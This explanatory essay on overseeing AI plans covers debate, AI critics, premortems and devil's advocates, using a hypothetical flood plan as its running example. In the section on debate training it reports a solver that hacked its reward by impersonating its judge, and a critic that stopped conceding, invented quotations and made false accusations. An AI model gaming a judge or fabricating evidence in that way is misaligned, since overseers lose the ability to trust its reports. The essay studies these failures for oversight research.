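A false summary does harm when nobody checks it, and an AI system rewarded for defeating plans would have a reason to check. It would also be rewarded for defeating the harmless version of the flood plan, so it would look for something alarming to say about that one too. Such opponents help people detect bad plans only if their criticism counts against bad plans more than against good ones.

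### The bet behind debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game for supervising AI systems that know more than their judges. Two systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a person decides which system won. In one example, a system recommends a holiday in Bali and its opponent objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. The first system replies that an express service takes two weeks. The judge only has to decide whether this reply answers the objection, and doesn't need to have thought of passports beforehand.

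The proposal rests on a bet that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, each side does best by telling the truth as convincingly as it can, because the other side would expose anything false. Each turn also lets the judge handle a harder kind of question. A safe plan has to pass against every objection, and a reply adds one more layer:

∃x ∀y ∃z φ(x, y, z)

Here some plan x has, for every objection y, an answer z that satisfies the judge.

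Irving and colleagues tried the idea on handwritten digits, with a simple program as the judge. When the program was given six pixels chosen at random, it recognised 59.4% of the digits. When two debaters chose the pixels, each arguing for a different digit, it recognised 88.9%. The debaters couldn't lie about the pixels they revealed, which made the honest side's job easier than it would be in an argument about a river.

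Later writers have questioned the bet. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) notes that misleading arguments may let a compelling lie win on questions such as which of two immigration policies is better for society. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) adds that how a debater frames true evidence can change how a judge interprets it. For example, a planner could truthfully say that the flood plan benefits more than 99% of the people along the river. A dishonest debater can also hide an error in an argument too long for anyone to search, as in the physics debates described earlier.

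The bet also doesn't cover sincere mistakes. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) points out that a system assigned to defend a wrong answer may believe it, and could then argue for it as effectively as its opponent argues for the truth. A planner whose model of the river leaves out silt would be in this position.

### Debates about a story the judge hasn't read

The early experiments with human judges used QuALITY, a set of hard multiple-choice questions about long stories. Alicia Parrish and colleagues (2022) showed judges one or two turns of argument written by people, but this did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy.

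Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, got a better result from a freer kind of debate. Their human debaters had read the story and could quote it, while the judge had not read it but could ask questions during the debate. Judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% in "consultancy", where a single adviser argues for one answer, which is wrong in half the cases. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many of the judges' mistakes with a single adviser happened because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

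In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) replaced the human debaters with language models. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 60% of the time without help. Weaker language models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%.

Several differences could explain why these results are so much better than Parrish's. The debates were longer, and software verified quotations, so debaters couldn't invent evidence. The debaters' skill mattered too. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that Michael and colleagues' format stopped working when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters.

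The most important reason is probably that the judges couldn't read the story. Almost any genuine quotation helps someone guess about a story they haven't read, so the rise from 60% to 88% partly measures how much of the story the judges got to see. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) notes that most of the positive findings on debate come from experiments that hide material from judges like this. A large 2024 study of AI judges found that when they could see everything the debaters saw, debate did not consistently beat letting them answer alone.

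Most of a long report is in effect hidden from an official who has little time to read it. A debater could quote the twelve rises from the twelve pages where they appear, and the planner couldn't deny them. But the debater couldn't do the same for the silt, because nothing in the report describes what the riverbed will be like in year 15.

### Judges who already have an opinion

Officials usually have a view on a plan before they assess it. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on 68 people with firm opinions about Covid-19, half mainstream and half sceptical. Participants said whether a factual claim was true, heard arguments from GPT-4o, and answered again. Two copies of the model argued opposite sides in 448 sessions, and a single copy argued for a randomly chosen side in another 448.

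Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a single adviser, it slipped from 61.4% to 60.0%. The published percentages for people with mainstream views show where the difference came from:

| | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong at first, then corrected | 42% | 43% |
| Right at first, then misled | 36% | 13% |

Debate corrected no more mistakes than a single adviser did, but far fewer people gave up a correct answer with debate, presumably because someone was defending it. Among the sceptics, the difference between the two methods could have been due to chance.

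The sessions in which a single adviser contradicted the participant are the closest match to a lone critic attacking a plan. Participants who started out wrong changed their minds 75% of the time, and those who started out right changed theirs 51% of the time, even though the adviser was mistaken. Treating these rates as the hit rate (H) and false-alarm rate (F) gives a d′ of about 0.65, so people could tell good objections from bad ones, but not well. The estimate is rough because those who started out right and those who started out wrong were often different people judging different claims.

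More capable advisers may make this worse. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes earlier work in which AI judges agreed more with stronger advisers and became less accurate.

Carro, Mester and colleagues reported a larger set of experiments, with 507 people, in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026). Each person judged one pair of statements on an unfamiliar scientific or technological topic. One pair was about whether American policy in the 1970s limited an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and no text was hidden from the judges. About half of the judges began with a false belief about the general topic.

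Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with a single adviser. The rise was statistically significant, but people who guessed badly the first time and then guessed again would also have moved up towards 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing. Judging by the percentages, 92 people saw a debate, so the 95% interval for their final accuracy is roughly 47% to 68%, which includes 50%. The difference in final accuracy between the debate and single-adviser groups could also be due to chance.

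Combining several judges' answers helped more. When Carro and colleagues grouped people's answers and weighted each vote by confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy (63.0% before and 62.2% after). A region could apply this cheaply by having several officials watch the same debate and vote before they talk to each other.

AI judges had mixed results after reading the debates. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, and Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied debate as a way of labelling a stronger model's answers, and found that it helps only when the debaters can tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge can. So two debaters who knew nothing about silt would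 not help the official.

### Critics that find flaws and invent them

A simpler arrangement uses a single critic instead of two debaters. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, William Saunders and colleagues (2022) trained language models to point out flaws in summaries. People who saw these criticisms found about 50% more flaws, including some in deliberately misleading summaries written by other people. The models also seemed to detect some flaws that their criticisms left out.

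Nat McAleese and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, did the same for computer code. Their critic caught more bugs than contractors paid to review the code, and reviewers preferred its criticisms to human ones in 63% of cases with naturally occurring errors. But it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones, so a person who can check objections can help remove the false ones.

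Newer critics can improve plans as well as judge them. In *SIMMER* (2026), a test of AI-written plans, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 cut the number of failures per plan by over 40% when they reviewed and revised their own work. Asking them to predict the effect of each step before taking it worked much better, removing 69% to 72% of latent failures. These figures count failures in the finished plans. A planner could use the method before showing the official a plan.

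Invented flaws have become a serious burden for people who maintain software. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) reports that the curl project, which makes a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for reports of security flaws after AI-written submissions pushed the share it could confirm below 5%.

Adding more critics doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In the same paper, over 80 AI agents, some of them assigned to refute the others, unanimously agreed that the OpenSSL encryption software had a flaw, which a single practical test disproved. *AnyPoC* (2026) shows that true and false reports both increase as AI systems use more computation to search for bugs, and proposes that a system should back each report with a program that triggers the bug. An official can similarly check an objection about the total of the twelve rises, but has no test to run on a warning that an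 embankment will burst in year 30.

Training can make a critic better at winning without making it more truthful. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. The solver's reward r was the share of the judge's eight votes that accepted its answer. In one version, the same model also played a critic, whose reward was 1 − r.

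Without the critic, the solver learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained comments impersonating the judge or a critic, and its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. With the critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic, and then stayed near that level. A solver trained on the correct answers reached 77.3%. This is the best evidence so far that an opponent can reduce the selection for looking good that worried Armstrong.

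The critic's behaviour was less encouraging. In early trials without a word limit, it won almost every time by writing at length, so the researchers limited it to between 50 and 150 words. They instructed it to confirm correct solutions, and at first it often did, but late in training it rarely conceded because conceding earned it nothing. Against a weakened judge, it invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the question.

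In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues trained the critic with the correct answers. It became good at recognising wrong solutions but was slow to learn how to convince the judge of the truth. An AI system could therefore correctly predict that the town will flood and still fail to convince the judge.

### Imagining that the plan has failed

People can also work out for themselves how a plan might fail. In *Performing a Project Premortem*, Klein (2007) describes an exercise in which a team hears a plan and the leader then announces that it has failed spectacularly. Each member privately writes down every reason they can think of for the failure, and the team reads the reasons out one at a time. In one session, a member who had been silent through a long meeting said that a piece of military software would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a shortcut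 but had been reluctant to mention it.

As Collins explains in *The premortem*, a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington found that people who treated an outcome as certain gave about 30% more reasons for it, but the researchers didn't assess whether the reasons were any good. Klein cited the study but misstated its finding, writing that imagining an event has already happened "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". The mistake has spread to a medical paper, *Multi-method approaches to develop and refine a tobacco cessation workflow*, which cites the study as showing a 30% gain in accuracy.

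An official who would have listed ten dangers now lists thirteen. But if the extra three are no more likely to be real than the first ten, the list contains 30% more of both real and imaginary dangers. The harmless version of the plan would also get three more.

Collins also describes two later experiments. In one, from 2010, Beth Veinott and colleagues had 178 students assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. A premortem lowered their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing its pros and cons did. Everyone assessed the same plan, so the experiment shows that premortems make people more suspicious, but it can't show whether people would have been less suspicious of a better plan.

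The other experiment comes closer to measuring detection. In 2016 Gallop and Bischoff gave teams drawn from 101 experienced managers and engineers a plan to add a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. The plan came from a real project that had run into dangers nobody foresaw. Teams that did a premortem identified more of those dangers than teams that brainstormed, and a panel judged more of their suggested risks to be both creative and plausible. This is good evidence that premortems raise H for plans that go wrong. The experiment didn't measure their effect on F, which would require a project that went well.

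EFCOG, a group of contractors at American government energy sites, reviewed 39 premortems at the Savannah River nuclear site and also concluded that they work well. Gandhi (2021), in *Problems with Premortems*, is more sceptical. In studies where 2,345 people predicted sports results or set themselves goals, imagining failure reduced overconfidence. But people tended to blame the imagined failure on bad luck or the weather instead of their own decisions, and they did no more than others to improve their results. The flood plan's designers might likewise blame a freak storm and never think of the wetlands they had drained.

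Miller and Rosenblum (2017), who had used premortems in government, warn that participants can also weaken a good plan in a futile attempt to remove all risk, and that a plan with very little risk may have little benefit.

Researchers have adapted the premortem for AI. *InvThink* (2025) applies it to the safety of language models. A prompt in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) has a model imagine that a forecast proved badly wrong, once because it was too high and once because it was too low. An official could similarly imagine first that approving the plan was a disaster, and then that rejecting it was.

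### Devil's advocates and sincere dissenters

Some organisations appoint a devil's advocate to argue against every proposal. In 1990, Charles Schwenk pooled earlier experiments on this practice and found that people made better decisions when a devil's advocate criticised an expert's recommendation than when they heard only the recommendation.

Appointing a critic seems to help a group less than having a member who truly disagrees. In 2001 Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared groups in which someone played devil's advocate with groups in which someone sincerely disagreed. The groups with a sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions. In a related experiment, a devil's advocate prompted people to think of more arguments for what they already believed.

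Part of the difference may be in how much an official can learn from the mere fact that someone objects. Suppose half of all plans are bad, and a sincere critic objects to 80% of the bad ones and 20% of the good ones. When this critic objects to a plan, the chance that it is bad rises from 50% to 80%, even before the official considers the reasons. If a devil's advocate objects to every plan, the chance stays at 50%, and the official learns something only if they can judge the objection itself.

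An AI critic could in principle be a sincere one, allowed to say that it found nothing wrong. Kenton and colleagues' critic was allowed to say this, but training made it stop doing so. In preliminary tests, letting the judge declare a draw gave results similar to or worse than those with no critic. Rewarding a critic for being right rather than for winning would give it less reason to object to everything, but someone would have to know the right answers to train it.

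### A frightening story about any plan

The main objection to showing worst cases is that almost every plan has one. A critic could truthfully tell the official that, under either version of the flood plan, an embankment could burst at night above a sleeping suburb.

Frightening stories also tend to crowd out the question of likelihood. In *Probability Neglect* (2002), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that when an outcome arouses strong feelings, people concentrate on how bad it is and pay little attention to how likely it is. Some of his evidence came from experiments by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, who asked people what they would pay to avoid a loss of $20 or a painful electric shock. The typical answers were:

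| | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

People paid 18 times as much to avoid a near-certain loss of money as to avoid an unlikely one. But they paid less than one and a half times as much to avoid a near-certain shock as an unlikely one, although the near-certain shock was 99 times as likely. If the official reacts to floods as these people reacted to shocks, a small chance of a flood from the harmless version will worry the official nearly as much as a near-certain flood from the flood plan.

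Monroe (2017) cites research in which people found it easier to imagine worst cases for future events than for past or present ones. Experiments on the conjunction fallacy also showed that detail makes a story seem more likely.

### Equal effort, stated chances and a right of answer

One reply is to have the critic examine every option equally hard, including doing nothing. Suppose the critic drafts many stories about each plan and presents only the most frightening, and that the stories' fright scores follow a standard bell curve regardless of the plan's quality. The highest score would average 1.5 among ten stories and 3.2 among 1,000. A plan with 1,000 stories would therefore look 1.7 standard deviations worse, on average, than an equally good plan with ten. Critics usually don't examine the option of rejecting a plan at all, which makes rejection look safer than it is.

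Equal effort removes this bias, but it doesn't help anyone tell the plans apart if the critic finds the same burst embankment in both. The critic also needs to report the harms on which the options differ, and to say how likely they are. For the flood plan, with invented chances over fifty years, the result might be:

| Option | Harm | Chance | Cost if it happens | Chance × cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
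| Flood plan | Burst embankment in the region | 5% | $3,000 million | $150 million |
| Flood plan | Regular floods in the town | 95% | $1,980 million | $1,881 million |
| Harmless version | Burst embankment in the region | 5% | $3,000 million | $150 million |
| No plan | Storm floods the region's main city | 10% | $3,000 million | $300 million |

The last column shows that the flood plan has by far the highest expected harm, but ranking the plans by the cost of their worst cases makes it look no more dangerous than the alternatives.

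Stating the chances isn't enough to make people use them, since Rottenstreich and Hsee's participants knew the exact figures. Listing the options together should help, because someone who sees 5% and 95% in the same column will find it hard to treat them alike. The multiplication is also already done in the last column, so the official doesn't have to weigh the chances by feeling.

A critic rewarded for winning has an incentive to exaggerate the chance of harm. One remedy is to score it on accuracy, for example with a penalty of (p − v)², where p is the chance it reports and v is 1 if the harm happens and 0 if not. If the critic estimates a 5% chance of a burst embankment, its expected penalty is 0.0475 if it reports 5% and 0.25 if it reports 50%. Nobody can apply this penalty to the town's floods until at least year 15. But the critic could predict how much silt settled in the first two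 years after a similar scheme elsewhere, and the official could check that prediction against existing records before deciding.

The remaining option is to let the planner answer the critic. Kenton and colleagues tested this by giving the solver a turn to respond. When they weakened the judge so that it was unlikely to solve the problems by itself, the extra turn kept it more reliable, and the solver became more accurate. In preliminary tests with the stronger judge, the extra turn made no difference. The solver didn't always argue honestly and used capital letters and accusations, but the judge went back to looking at the mathematics. An official who can't forecast how a riverbed will change is more like the weakened judge.

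Letting the planner reply should mainly protect good plans, as the second voice did in the Covid-19 debates. The planner could answer the embankment story by pointing out that both versions carry the same 5% risk. But it could also dispute the 95% chance of floods in the town, and the official might not know whom to believe.

The comparison with the harmless version makes that dispute less important. Over fifty years the flood plan saves $2,000 million, but subtracting both of its harms leaves a loss of $31 million. If the planner persuaded the official that the chance of floods was 90% rather than 95%, the loss would become a gain of $68 million, and an official who looked at this plan alone might approve it. The harmless version saves $1,500 million and has an expected harm of $150 million, for a net gain of $1,350 million. The flood plan beats that only if the chance of floods in the town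 is below about 25%. The official therefore only has to judge whether the chance could be that low, not whether the critic's 95% is right.
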